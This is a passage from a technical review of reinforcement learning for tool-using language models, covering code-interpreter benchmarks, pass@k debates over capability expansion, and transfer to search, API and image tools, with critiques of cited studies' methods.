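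*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models could often complete the text of older problems, while a Llama model almost never could. The Qwen2.5 models' completion rate was close to zero on AIME 2025, which took place after their release.

Memorised answers raise both text-only and tool-using scores, so they don't necessarily exaggerate the tool's benefit. They could even make it look smaller, because code can't improve an answer the model already remembers. ETIR's lead over Oat-Zero is larger on AIME 2025 (18.8 points) than on the older AIME 2024 (11.0 points). Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain the interpreter's benefit, although it makes the absolute scores unreliable.

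*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports that a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or OLMo models, even though it teaches them nothing about mathematics. Researchers who compare a trained tool-using Qwen model with an untrained text-only one may therefore credit the interpreter with this improvement. Using a text-only model trained in the same way avoids this mistake, and repeating the experiment with another model family would be better still.

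AIME 2025 has since become too easy for the strongest tool-using models. The 30-billion-parameter TRICE model scored 99.2% with Python, or 238 correct answers out of 240. Without Python it scored 89.2%, so no tool could have added more than 10.8 points. APEX 2025, a collection of olympiad problems, is so hard that the same model scored 0% without Python and 16.7% with it. Every APEX score that Cheng and colleagues list is a multiple of 1/36, so the gain is probably only six correct answers. BeyondAIME leaves room for scores to rise or fall, since the model scored 71.0% without Python and 82.5% with it.

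### A fair test

A fair test would combine matched training with an on-off comparison, and measure cost as well as accuracy:

- Train a text-only model and a tool-using model from the same checkpoint, with the same problems, algorithm and reward. Give both enough tokens to finish their solutions, and spend equal effort on tuning them.
- Repeat each training run with at least three seeds and report the runs that collapse. Compare the models after equal training time as well as after equal numbers of steps.
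- Test the tool-using model with a working interpreter, with the same prompt but a disabled interpreter, and with an ordinary text prompt. Compare all three with the text-only model.
- Use problems published after the models' training data ends, and choose them so that the text-only model solves roughly a third to two-thirds. Label them by type before seeing any results.
- Record generated tokens, re-read tokens, program running time and total elapsed time. Let the text-only model spend any budget it has left on longer reasoning or on voting among several answers.
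- Publish the score on every problem, along with the paired difference and its standard error. If the test contains several variants of one problem, treat them as a cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows that ignoring such clusters can make the standard error look less than a third of its true size.

Such a test needs far more problems than one AIME exam has. Suppose the difference between the two models on a single problem has a standard deviation of 0.4, close to the 0.43 in the example with 12 and 16 solved problems. About 500 problems would then be needed to detect a true gain of 5 points 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 problems, the gain would have to be about 20 points to be detected as often.

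## Whether code execution extends what a model can solve

A tool-using model can outscore a text-only one because it solves problems the other never solves, or because it succeeds more often on problems both can solve. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases. Either kind of gain could also come from the interpreter or from the training, so three claims need separate tests:

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
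|---|---|
| The interpreter makes more problems solvable | One model with and without the interpreter, many samples per problem |
| Training makes more problems solvable | A trained and an untrained model, both with the interpreter, many samples per problem |
| Training makes success more frequent on problems that were already solvable | The same two models, average accuracy of a single attempt |

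Few researchers dispute the last claim. The other two depend on what counts as solvable, because a language model assigns every possible text some probability, however small. Researchers usually count a problem as solvable if at least one of $k$ samples is correct (pass@k), with $k$ in the tens or hundreds.

Whether a problem counts as newly solvable after training can depend on $k$, the number of samples drawn. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 64 samples will include a success 6% of the time, and 1,024 samples will include one 64% of the time. If training raises the success rate to 5%, 64 samples will include a success 96% of the time. An experiment with 64 samples would then probably record the problem as newly solvable, although training only made a rare success more frequent.

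### The case against text-only training

The best-known sceptical result is about reinforcement learning without tools. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and image problems before and after such training. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples per problem, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9% at $k = 128$. Two of the strongest trained models, Oat-Zero and DAPO, started nearly 30% ahead of their base models and were still overtaken.

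Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model produces solutions the base model can already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. They find that distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, can add new reasoning patterns.

A base model will guess some answers correctly if it gets hundreds of attempts, so its solutions to the problems it rarely solved were read to check the reasoning. At least one correct solution had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for 5 of 6 AIME 2024 problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but the programming results also suggest that the base model's successes are not just lucky guesses, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

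*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this limit, arguing that a training curriculum can enable a model to solve problems its base model cannot, even when it reasons only in text. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that interacting with an environment over several turns might also make this possible. A code interpreter provides that kind of interaction.

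### What an interpreter adds to a model's support

In August 2025, Lin and Xu published what they describe as the first formal proof that tools expand a model's capabilities. The proof centers on the model's support, the set of all texts $y$ that it can produce for a problem $x$ with non-zero probability. They start from the result in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can't add to this set because it can't reward a solution the model never samples.

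Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing, since language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, which leaves out texts below a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\operatorname{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{y : p(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon\}$$

Their next premise is that a model with an interpreter can still write anything it could write without one, by never calling it. This is true of the plain support but not necessarily of the empirical support. Suppose a text solution has probability 0.001 without the interpreter and the threshold is 0.0005. If the model opens a code block nine times in ten when it has the interpreter, the probability of the text solution falls to about 0.0001, below the threshold.

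Models do lose solutions this way in practice. When Cheng and colleagues offered Python to the untrained 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model, its pass@4 on BeyondAIME fell from 79% to 68%, even though the model almost never called it.

The proof then has to show that running code adds something. It uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of $m$ bits for each input and always repeats the same string for the same input. If a solution $y^*$ has to contain that string, a model with access to the oracle can look it up, while a text-only model has to guess:

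$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

With $m = 20$, the guess is right about once in a million attempts. For any threshold between the two probabilities, the solution is in the tool-using model's empirical support but not in the text-only model's.

This step is sound for the empirical support but not for the plain support, because $2^{-m}$ is still greater than zero. The proof therefore shows that the tool-using model's support contains the text-only model's under one definition, and that the two differ under another, but the theorem needs both results under the same definition. The proof supports only the weaker claim that some solutions are practically out of reach without the tool.

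The threshold is also hard to relate to real sampling. If a model writes a 500-token solution and gives each token a probability of 0.95, the whole text has a probability of about seven in a trillion. A threshold high enough to matter for a few hundred samples would exclude nearly every complete solution, with or without a tool. The total probability of all correct solutions matters more, and pass@k measures it.

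Ordinary mathematics also differs from a random oracle. A model can count the multiples of 15 below 1000 by reasoning in text, so it doesn't have to guess the interpreter's output. For problems like these, the argument that code execution extends what a model can solve has to rest on how much text the calculation takes.

### A search over a million cases

Take the question of how many integers from 1 to 1,000,000 are divisible by the sum of their digits. One line of code answers it:

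```python
print(sum(n % sum(map(int, str(n))) == 0 for n in range(1, 1_000_001)))
```

The program takes a few dozen tokens and prints a single number. If a model checked the million integers in text at ten tokens each, it would need ten million tokens. Lin and Xu's experiments allowed 16,384 tokens per response, enough for about 1,600 integers. Even without a token limit, a model that got 99.999% of the checks right would have a 0.005% chance of making no mistakes.

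Lin and Xu call a strategy feasible under a budget of $B$ tokens if the model can write at least one version of it that fits. The budget covers the prompt, the model's text and the tool's output. For any fixed budget, a large enough search is feasible as a program but not as text. This is the most convincing part of their argument, since real systems always have a token limit.

However, the result is about strategies, and a problem may have more than one. Suppose the question were how many integers up to a million are divisible by 3 or 5 but not both. Checking every case in text would take just as long, but the formula $333{,}333 + 200{,}000 - 2 \times 66{,}666 = 400{,}001$ gives the answer in one line. Competition problems nearly always have a shortcut, because contestants have to solve them by hand.

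One of Lin and Xu's own examples has such a shortcut. A polygon with $m$ sides of length $a$ and $n$ sides of length $b$ fits in a circle of radius $a+b$, and the task is to count the pairs $(m, n)$ up to 100 for which this is possible with $a \ne b$. Writing $x$ for $a/(a+b)$, the model derived the condition

$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

The model then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution, and answered 940. The problem can also be solved by hand, because the left side is $n\pi/6$ at $x = 0$ and $m\pi/6$ at $x = 1$. It passes through $\pi$ in between only if one of $m$ and $n$ is below 6 and the other above 6, which gives $2 \times 5 \times 94 = 940$ pairs. The interpreter let the model succeed without this observation. A text-only model can therefore fail on a problem that another text-only model solves easily by finding the shortcut.

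### Does the theorem apply to training?

The theorem compares the same language model with and without a tool. It supports the claim that the interpreter makes more problems solvable, but not the claim that training does. The result from *The Invisible Leash* also applies to tool-using models, so training can't give such a model a solution that the untrained model with the same tool had no chance of producing.

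In practice this limit is not strict, because training on one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. Suppose an untrained model writes code in 1% of its attempts at a problem, and 1% of those programs solve the problem. The model then succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If training on other problems raises code use to 95%, the success rate on this problem rises to about 1%, even if the model never solved it during training. Its pass@256 would rise from 2.5% to 91%. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

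### Up to 256 samples per problem

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared it with the original Qwen3-8B reasoning in text. These are the pass@k scores, with the tool-using model first:

| $k$ | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 / 63.3 | 68.4 / 51.8 | 51.3 / 35.9 |
| 16 | 90.2 / 83.1 | 91.2 / 76.1 | 72.3 / 55.7 |
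| 256 | 96.7 / 90.0 | 96.7 / 86.7 | 82.0 / 68.4 |

At $k = 256$, the gaps on the two AIME exams are only two and three problems, so the Omni-MATH column is the most informative. On Omni-MATH, the tool-using model solved about 79 problems that the text-only model missed, and the reverse was true for about nine. With eight samples, the tool-using model scored 68.7%, slightly more than the text-only model with 256.

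The two models differ in training as well as in tool access. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only model but left it out of this comparison. If Yue and colleagues are right, the untrained model does better than the trained text-only model at large $k$, so omitting the trained one probably didn't exaggerate the gap. The token limit may have exaggerated it, because Qwen3-8B tends to write long solutions, and a solution cut off before it reaches an answer counts as wrong. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how much of the gap depends on the limit.

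Lin and Xu also tested whether the tool helps only with problems that are easy to program. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (abstract) to 5 (solvable with a textbook algorithm), based on the problem and an outline of its solution. The tool's advantage was largest for the most programmable problems, but it was still about 9 points at $k = 256$ for those rated 2.5 or lower. Lin and Xu conclude that the tool also helps with abstract reasoning.

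That may be true, but a problem with an abstract reference solution may still be easier to solve numerically. In one of their examples, which asks for the largest constant with a certain property, the model found $\sqrt{3}$ in a simple case and used Python to try others before attempting a proof. The benchmark checks only the final answer, so the proof didn't have to be valid.

### The untrained model catches up

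ETIR's pass@k experiment better separates the effect of the tool from the effect of training, because it also tests the base model with code. Bai and colleagues compared four combinations, all derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model and a trained model, each with text only and with code. To use code, the base model needed only a prompt saying that it could write Python and would receive the results.

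Code beat text at every $k$ shown, but at large $k$ the base model with code matched or beat the trained model with code. So for this model family, the interpreter seems to make more problems solvable, while training mainly makes the model succeed more often. The published curves don't give the exact gaps or crossing points.

A model's pass@$k$ can fall at large $k$ while its average accuracy improves. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each in 5% of its attempts. After training, the model solves one in 90% of its attempts and the other in only 0.1%. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. A narrow habit of tool use would produce this kind of loss of variety.

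Lucky guesses may explain part of the base model's advantage. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Real guesses are neither random nor independent, but a base model's more varied answers give it more chances to guess correctly. Unlike Yue and colleagues, Bai and colleagues don't report checking the reasoning behind the correct answers.

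The text-only baseline also changed between versions of the paper:

| | 2025 version | AAAI version |
|---|---|---|
| "RL text" | The tool-trained model, with no code execution | A model trained with ordinary text-only reinforcement learning |
| Benchmarks | AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OlymMATH easy and hard | AIME 2024 and 2025 |

In the 2025 version, this baseline measures how much the trained model depends on the interpreter. By the end of training, the model used code in nearly all its responses, so its score dropped sharply without code execution, as expected. This makes it a weak stand-in for text-only reasoning in general. The baseline in the AAAI version is fairer, but Bai and colleagues give no details of how they trained it. The change doesn't affect the comparison between the trained and untrained models with code, which uses neither baseline.

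Lin and Xu's tool-using model stayed ahead at every $k$, but this is compatible with ETIR's result because they compared a trained model using code with an untrained model using text. If the interpreter accounts for most of the gap at large $k$, an untrained Qwen3-8B with a suitable prompt and enough samples might also have caught up. It might not have, though, because Qwen3 models rarely call a tool without training.

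### A counterexample from search

Evidence that training itself can make more problems solvable comes from agents that search for information. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, argue that for these agents the number of tool calls matters as well as the number of attempts. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up the director before searching for the nationality. If the agent can search only once per attempt, extra attempts don't help unless it already knows one of the facts.

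They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions, either by fine-tuning it on worked examples or by GRPO. They then counted how many of 100 test questions of each kind each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt:

| Questions | Untrained | Fine-tuned | GRPO | Gained with GRPO | Lost with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
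| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the dependent searches, the GRPO model and the untrained model were nearly tied with few samples, but the GRPO model's lead widened as $k$ grew. Yue and colleagues found the opposite for text-only reasoning. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach an agent new capabilities.

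The numbers are too small to settle the question. Only six questions changed, so a split of five to one could easily be chance. On mathematics, which was not in the training data, three questions were gained and three lost. The difference between the two training methods is more convincing. On dependent searches, the GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, while the reverse happened only once.

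Zhai and colleagues' explanation is also close to that of Yue and colleagues. They say that training reweights the agent's existing strategies towards those that more often lead to correct answers, mainly by improving how it uses the information it finds. If so, the untrained model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" questions, but too rarely to succeed in 64 attempts. Sampling it several thousand times on the five newly solved questions would test this with little compute.

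This finding may not carry over to a code interpreter, because a search agent has to read one result before writing the next query, while a single Python program can pass values from one step to the next. With code, extra turns help mainly when the model has to see an output before deciding what to compute next. This may be one reason SimpleTIR's AIME 2024 scores didn't clearly improve with a higher turn limit.

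### What the code does in solved problems

Pass@k shows whether code helps but not how. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash label each problem that their 30-billion-parameter model solved on the basis of the main purpose of its code:

- **Discovery:** computing small cases to find a pattern.
- **Search:** going through a large set of candidates.
- **Computation:** doing arithmetic or algebra that the model has already planned.
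- **Checking:** testing a result the model reached in text.

They report that the model used code more often to explore and discover than just to calculate. One of their examples of discovery shows why exploring can matter. In this problem, an integer $k$ is good if there are positive integers $a < b$ with $a^3 = (ka+1)b + k$, and the task is to find the sum of all good $k$ up to 1997. The model's program tried values of $a$ up to 2,000 and found 16 good numbers: every integer from 2 to 12, then 27, 30, 64, 112 and 418.

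Adding up these 16 numbers would give the wrong answer, but the unbroken run from 2 to 12 is the useful clue. Taking $a = k^3$ and $b = k^5 - k$ always satisfies the equation, and the run stops at 12 only because $13^3 = 2{,}197$ exceeds the search limit. Every $k$ from 2 to 1997 is therefore good, and the sum is 1,995,002. To find them all through this family of solutions, a program would have to try values of $a$ up to about eight billion. The model still had to generalise from the pattern in the interpreter's output.

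The labels don't show whether the model needed the code. One example of search is to find the largest sum of five evenly spaced numbers in a ring of 60, where neighbours differ by at most 1 and all 60 numbers add up to zero. The model used an optimisation program to find the answer, 15. One can also get 15 by hand, by letting the numbers rise and fall in five equal peaks, each of which has to be 3 for the total to be zero.

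A single label also leaves out a lot when a solution has many calls. In the bead-counting problem from the first section, the trained model had the answer, 88, after two calls and used seven more to check it. Cheng and colleagues labelled only solved problems, so we cannot tell whether discovery is more common in successes than in failures.

They also argue that code lets a model solve search problems that larger text-only models can't. The average scores only partly support this. Their model with Python beat text-only DeepSeek-V3.2 by 5.3 points on IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, but by only 1.7 points on HMMT 2025, or about four answers out of 240.

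The model's reasoning between calls may matter as much as the code. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues compared three models on symbolic puzzles with an interpreter in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (June 2026). Qwen3-8B solved 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%. According to a language model that judged the responses, all three regularly broke problems into smaller goals, but Qwen3-8B more often verified results and worked backwards from the goal. It also abandoned a failed approach and tried another in 44% of its responses, compared with 9% and 7% for the others.

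These models differ in many ways, so the habits may not be what makes Qwen3-8B better. To test this, Payoungkhamdee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite ReTool's example solutions to include the habits, then used them for fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. These are the final averages on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500:

| Starting model | Ordinary examples | Examples with the habits |
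|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 65.6 |

The habits clearly improved one model's score and slightly improved another's, but Qwen3-8B's score fell by more than 8 points. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning shortened its responses too much and that the rewritten examples made it use words such as "wait" and "check", which often mark a change of mind, less often. Qwen3-8B had already verified its results in at least 96% of its puzzle responses, so it had little to learn from the rewritten examples, which may have replaced habits that worked better.

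## Transfer to other tasks and tools

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from mathematics problems and a Python interpreter. Training could generalise beyond them in three ways:

- **Task transfer:** a model trained with an interpreter on one kind of problem uses the same interpreter well on others, such as chemistry questions.
- **Method transfer:** a training method that works with an interpreter also works when researchers train a model with another tool, such as a search engine.
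- **Tool transfer:** a model trained only with an interpreter can use a tool it never had in training, without any further training.

At the end of the ETIR paper, Bai and colleagues call their method "inherently extensible to other external tools". By this claim, someone could use the same precise boundaries, masking and rising call budget to train a model to search, for example. This is a prediction, because they tested the method only with code on mathematics and left other tools to future work. The claim is about the training method and doesn't imply that the trained ETIR model could use a search engine.

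### From mathematics to other subjects

In October 2025, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, tested task transfer. They trained Qwen2.5 models to use Python on mathematics problems alone, with a reward for the right answer and another for correctly formatted calls. They then tested the models on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), questions that require applying a theorem (TheoremQA), and a set from WebInstruct that includes physics, biology, business and philosophy:

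| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained, text only | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 1.1 |
| 7B, untrained, with Python | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 0.6 |
| 7B, trained with Python | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 | 36.7 |
| 32B, untrained, text only | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 1.6 |
| 32B, untrained, with Python | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 | 5.0 |
| 32B, trained with Python | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 56.7 |

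On the three broader benchmarks, the trained models averaged 8.5 and 10.2 points more than the untrained text-only ones. The trained 7-billion-parameter model also continued to call Python, taking more turns and writing shorter responses in all five WebInstruct subjects that Chen, Yang and colleagues examined. The benchmark gains don't depend on their particular method, since SimpleTIR's 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.4 points on the same three benchmarks.

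It is less clear that the interpreter caused the gains, because there is no comparison model trained on the same mathematics problems in text alone. Such a model might also have improved at science questions. Accuracy rose even in philosophy, where few questions are likely to need a program.

Some of the improvement may come from learning to format answers correctly. Chen, Yang and colleagues describe the untrained models as instruction-tuned, but the smaller one's MATH500 scores exactly match those Xue and colleagues reported for the base model, and base models often fail to give answers in the required form. When Chen, Yang and colleagues removed the two-part reward, the trained model still reached 37.5% on AIME 2024 but only 60.2% on WebInstruct, no better than the untrained model. So a model can get much better at mathematics with Python without improving on other subjects.

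One of their own examples shows a risk of using an interpreter outside mathematics. The task is to find the equilibrium pressure of nitric oxide (NO) in the reaction $2\,\text{NOCl} \rightleftharpoons 2\,\text{NO} + \text{Cl}_2$, given $K_p = 0.060$ and starting pressures of 675 torr for NOCl, 43 torr for NO and 23 torr for $\text{Cl}_2$. The model's program puts these pressures into the equilibrium formula in torr and gets about 37 torr. By the usual convention, $K_p$ is for pressures in atmospheres, and converting the units gives about 265 torr. The program runs without an error either way, so running it doesn't reveal the unit mistake.

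### Training on 107 tasks at once

Another way to make a model more general is to train it on more kinds of problems. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Code-Interpreter*, collected 144 reasoning and planning tasks, including logic puzzles and rearranging stacks of blocks. They used 107 for training and 37 for testing. They trained Qwen2.5 models first on 6,500 correct solutions by GPT-4o and then with GRPO.

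Ordinary GRPO helped less as the number of tasks grew. With 50 examples per task, training on one task raised the average score by up to 27.4 points, but training on 107 tasks raised it by only 3.3. Chen, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the tasks and a shortage of useful examples. On many tasks the model scored below 10%, and often 0%, so most groups of rollouts had equal rewards and produced no reward gradient.

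Their solution was to start with the questions that promised the most learning. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model answered every question 20 times, five times under each of four strategies. The strategies were text only, code only, a free choice between them, and a choice guided by a second copy of the model. Each question then got a score for its improvement potential, where $p$ is the share of those answers that were correct:

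$$\Pi = 4p(1-p)$$

A question that the model solved 10 times out of 20 scores 1, and one that it solved twice scores 0.36. Training began with the highest-scoring quarter of the questions and added the next quarter after every 150 steps. These are the 14-billion-parameter model's results on the 37 test tasks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, text only | 44.1 |
| None, with the interpreter | 44.4 |
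| Fine-tuning only | 60.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary GRPO | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO staged by difficulty | 66.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO staged by potential | 72.4 |

The final model slightly outscored GPT-4o with its own interpreter, at 70.9%. Fine-tuning accounts for 16.0 of the 28.3 points it gained, and staged reinforcement learning for the other 12.3. Ordinary GRPO would have added only 3.5. The models with 3 and 7 billion parameters gained about 10 points from staged training and 3.5 from ordinary training.

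Staged GRPO brought little improvement without cold-start fine-tuning first, probably because the model solved too few questions to learn from. The last stage also added little, so leaving out the lowest-scoring quarter might save computation without lowering accuracy.

The interpreter itself seems to have helped, because Chen, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same number of text-only solutions, and it improved less, especially on the test tasks. But the test tasks come from the same three collections as the training tasks, so some probably resemble training tasks closely. As a stricter check, they trained a model on tasks from two collections and tested it on the third, Big-Bench-Hard. It did about as well as the original model, which had trained on tasks from all three. This is good evidence that what the model learned transfers to other tasks, at least among puzzles that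 a program can check.

### How other tools differ from an interpreter

Lin and Xu argue that their reasoning about code also applies to search engines, checkers and external memory. A tool can extend what a model is able to solve, they say, even if it returns different results each time. That may be right, but their argument is about which solutions a model can reach, and a tool can make a solution reachable without making it easy to learn. How well a training method carries over probably depends on properties such as these:

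| Property | Code interpreter | Search engine | Function calls | Image tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same call, same result | Usually | Only with a fixed collection of documents | Depends on the state of the system | Yes for cropping |
| Informative errors | Yes, for code that crashes | Rarely; a poor query still returns text | Often for malformed calls, not for wrong choices | Rarely; a badly chosen crop is still an image |
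| Output length | Often one line | Several passages or pages | Usually a short record | A whole image |
| Delay | Milliseconds to a time limit | Network delay, unless local | Varies with the service | Short for the crop, longer for reading it |
| Can be undone | Yes, in a sandbox | Nothing to undo | Often not, as with a sent message | Nothing to undo |

GRPO compares rollouts less reliably when equivalent tool calls can return different results. Suppose eight rollouts use differently worded but equally good search queries, each with a 70% chance of finding the page that leads to the right answer. About 94% of such groups will contain both successes and failures, so training will reinforce wordings that succeeded by luck. These updates cancel out on average but add noise. An interpreter adds much less of this noise because programs that do the same calculation return the same number, even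 if they are written differently.

Informative errors allow a model to repair its calls. In one of Chen, Liu and colleagues' block-stacking examples, the model's first search program hit the 60-second limit. After reading the timeout message, the model switched to a more efficient algorithm and found a solution. A search engine returns no such message when a query is poor. Methods that favour rollouts with few failed calls, such as the resampling in rStar2-Agent, would therefore have few errors by which to compare rollouts.

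When a tool returns long outputs, feedback masking should matter more, and a rising call budget should be more useful if its benefit comes from limiting unfamiliar text early in training. Slow tools strengthen the case for asynchronous training. If a tool's actions can't be undone, the model has to practise in a simulator, because GRPO needs several attempts at every problem and most early attempts may fail.

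Void-turn filtering is harder to transfer to conversations, where a turn without a tool call or a final answer may be appropriate. Function calling can also fail in ways specific to it, such as when control tokens spread into ordinary replies.

### Training with a search engine

Results from search fit the prediction about masking, since removing the mask reduced accuracy several times as much in Search-R1 as in ETIR. Search training was also unstable under GRPO, both in Search-R1 and in later experiments by Deng and colleagues, who addressed the problem by penalizing updates that make successful turns less likely. This penalty doesn't rely on anything specific to search, so it would be worth testing with an interpreter.

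These experiments are easier to run with a fixed collection of documents than with live web search. A local search engine can return the same passages every time and has no network delay, so it avoids two of the difficulties in the table. *AutoTIR* (2025), for example, trains one model to choose between Python and a search engine that retrieves from local databases.

Feng and colleagues tested ReTool with Bing, a live search engine. It scored 46.6% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and 26.5% on BrowseComp-ZH, a test of web browsing in Chinese. The best competing system built on the same 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.7% and 14.1%. The kind of transfer this shows is unclear, because Feng and colleagues write in the main text that they "applied ReTool with the Bing Search tool" but don't say there whether they trained the model to search. If they did, the result supports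 method transfer. If they gave Bing to the model trained with code, it would be a rare test of tool transfer.

### Zooming in on images

Image tools are a harder test of method transfer because they return pictures instead of text. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about the 3D layout of photographs, such as which of two objects a man is facing. The model could zoom in on part of the photograph, and at the start it did so in about 20% of rollouts. They compared five ways of training it:

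| Training | Accuracy | Rollouts with a tool call at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 2% |
| Tool banned | 58.1 | 0% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 59.9 | 100% |
| Entropy regularisation | 62.9 | 3% |
| Entropy regularisation, tool banned | 57.8 | 0% |

Entropy regularisation is an entropy bonus, here with a strength that adapts during training:

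$$\lambda_t = 0.03\,\max(0.9 - H_t,\ 0)$$

$H_t$ is the average entropy per token in the current batch. The bonus has a strength of 0.012 at an entropy of 0.5 and switches off at 0.9 or above. A fixed bonus worked less well in preliminary tests. A small one had no effect, and larger ones could lead to mixed-language text or endless repetition.

The best model hardly used the tool by the end of training. Kim and colleagues suggest that early tool use teaches the model where to look, and that the model no longer needs the tool later. They also found that varied tool use matters more than frequent tool use. A bonus for using the tool led to about three times as many crops as ordinary training, but the crops overlapped just as much. Entropy regularisation reduced the overlap.

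The strongest support for this explanation is the 5.1-point gap between the two entropy runs, since only one of them could use the tool. The 1.1-point gap between ordinary training and training with the tool banned is too small to add much support. Banning a tool that the starting model had learned to use may itself hurt performance. The 62.9% figure is the run's highest validation score, so it probably overstates the run's performance a little.

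Kim and colleagues repeated the main comparison on medical images, with tools that included text recognition and object detection. Ordinary training scored 46.3%, the tool bonus 47.2% and entropy regularisation 48.8%. The methods ranked in the same order as in the main comparison, but the scores represent 209, 213 and 220 correct answers out of 451, so the differences could be due to chance.

For code, the adaptive bonus is the part most worth trying, since a bonus that switches off when entropy is high should be less risky than a fixed one. The decline in tool use is more likely to be harmful with code. A model can learn to detect a small object in a photograph without using a tool, because the photograph is still in its input, but it can't learn to check a million cases without running a program.

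### Calls without the returned image

In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the returned image matters. In their method, TextCall, the model writes its reasoning and the code for a crop as usual, but the software returns only a note that it has skipped the cropped image. The software does this during both training and testing, so the model never learns to expect an image. The original picture stays in the model's context.

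Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model were fine-tuned on the same 65,000 examples. The copy that received cropped images averaged 69.8% on six visual benchmarks, and the TextCall copy, which did not receive them, averaged 71.2%. TextCall also cut the average time per question from 4.12 to 2.91 seconds, mainly because the model had no extra images to process.

To find out what the text contributes, Shao and colleagues gave another model, Gemini-3-Flash, different parts of 1,000 training examples:

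| Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 51.2 |
| Question and image | 73.5 |
| Question and text of the call | 73.1 |
| All three | 79.4 |

The text of the call was about as useful as the image. This text includes the reasoning before the first crop, which the model wrote after seeing the whole picture, so it may describe what is there and sometimes imply the answer. The test therefore shows that the text contains much of the needed information, but not that writing a call helps a model discover it.

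They also removed parts of the text from a smaller training set. The model averaged 73.1% on three benchmarks when trained on both reasoning and crop code, 66.3% with only the reasoning, and 61.8% with only the code, so both parts seem to contribute.

However, both fine-tuned copies outperform the original model only when it is asked to use tools, which lowers its average on the six benchmarks to 60.8%. When it answers directly, it averages 73.9%, higher than either copy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that returned crops add little on these benchmarks than that tool calls improve visual reasoning.

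Under reinforcement learning, the model that received images stopped calling the tool by step 300, while the TextCall model settled at a call rate of 75%. But reinforcement learning lowered TextCall's average across six benchmarks from 71.2% to 69.3%, according to the scores Shao and colleagues list. They used one base model and one random seed, and acknowledge that returned images may matter in other tasks.

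TextCall would probably fail with a code interpreter, because a program's output is often new information, whereas a crop mostly repeats part of a picture the model already has. When Cheng and colleagues took the interpreter away from a model fine-tuned only on tool-use solutions, it invented outputs and its accuracy fell sharply. That model had been trained with real outputs, so a fair comparison would train a model without them from the start.

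### A tool the model has never used

The closest evidence on tool transfer comes from *Knowledge is Not Enough*, in which Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained a model to call online services known as APIs. The model sees only the names of the APIs and has to remember how each one works. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the documentation of movie-related APIs and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to complete requests with them. They subtracted the weights before reinforcement learning from the weights after it and called the difference a skill vector. They then added this vector to models fine-tuned on other categories of API:

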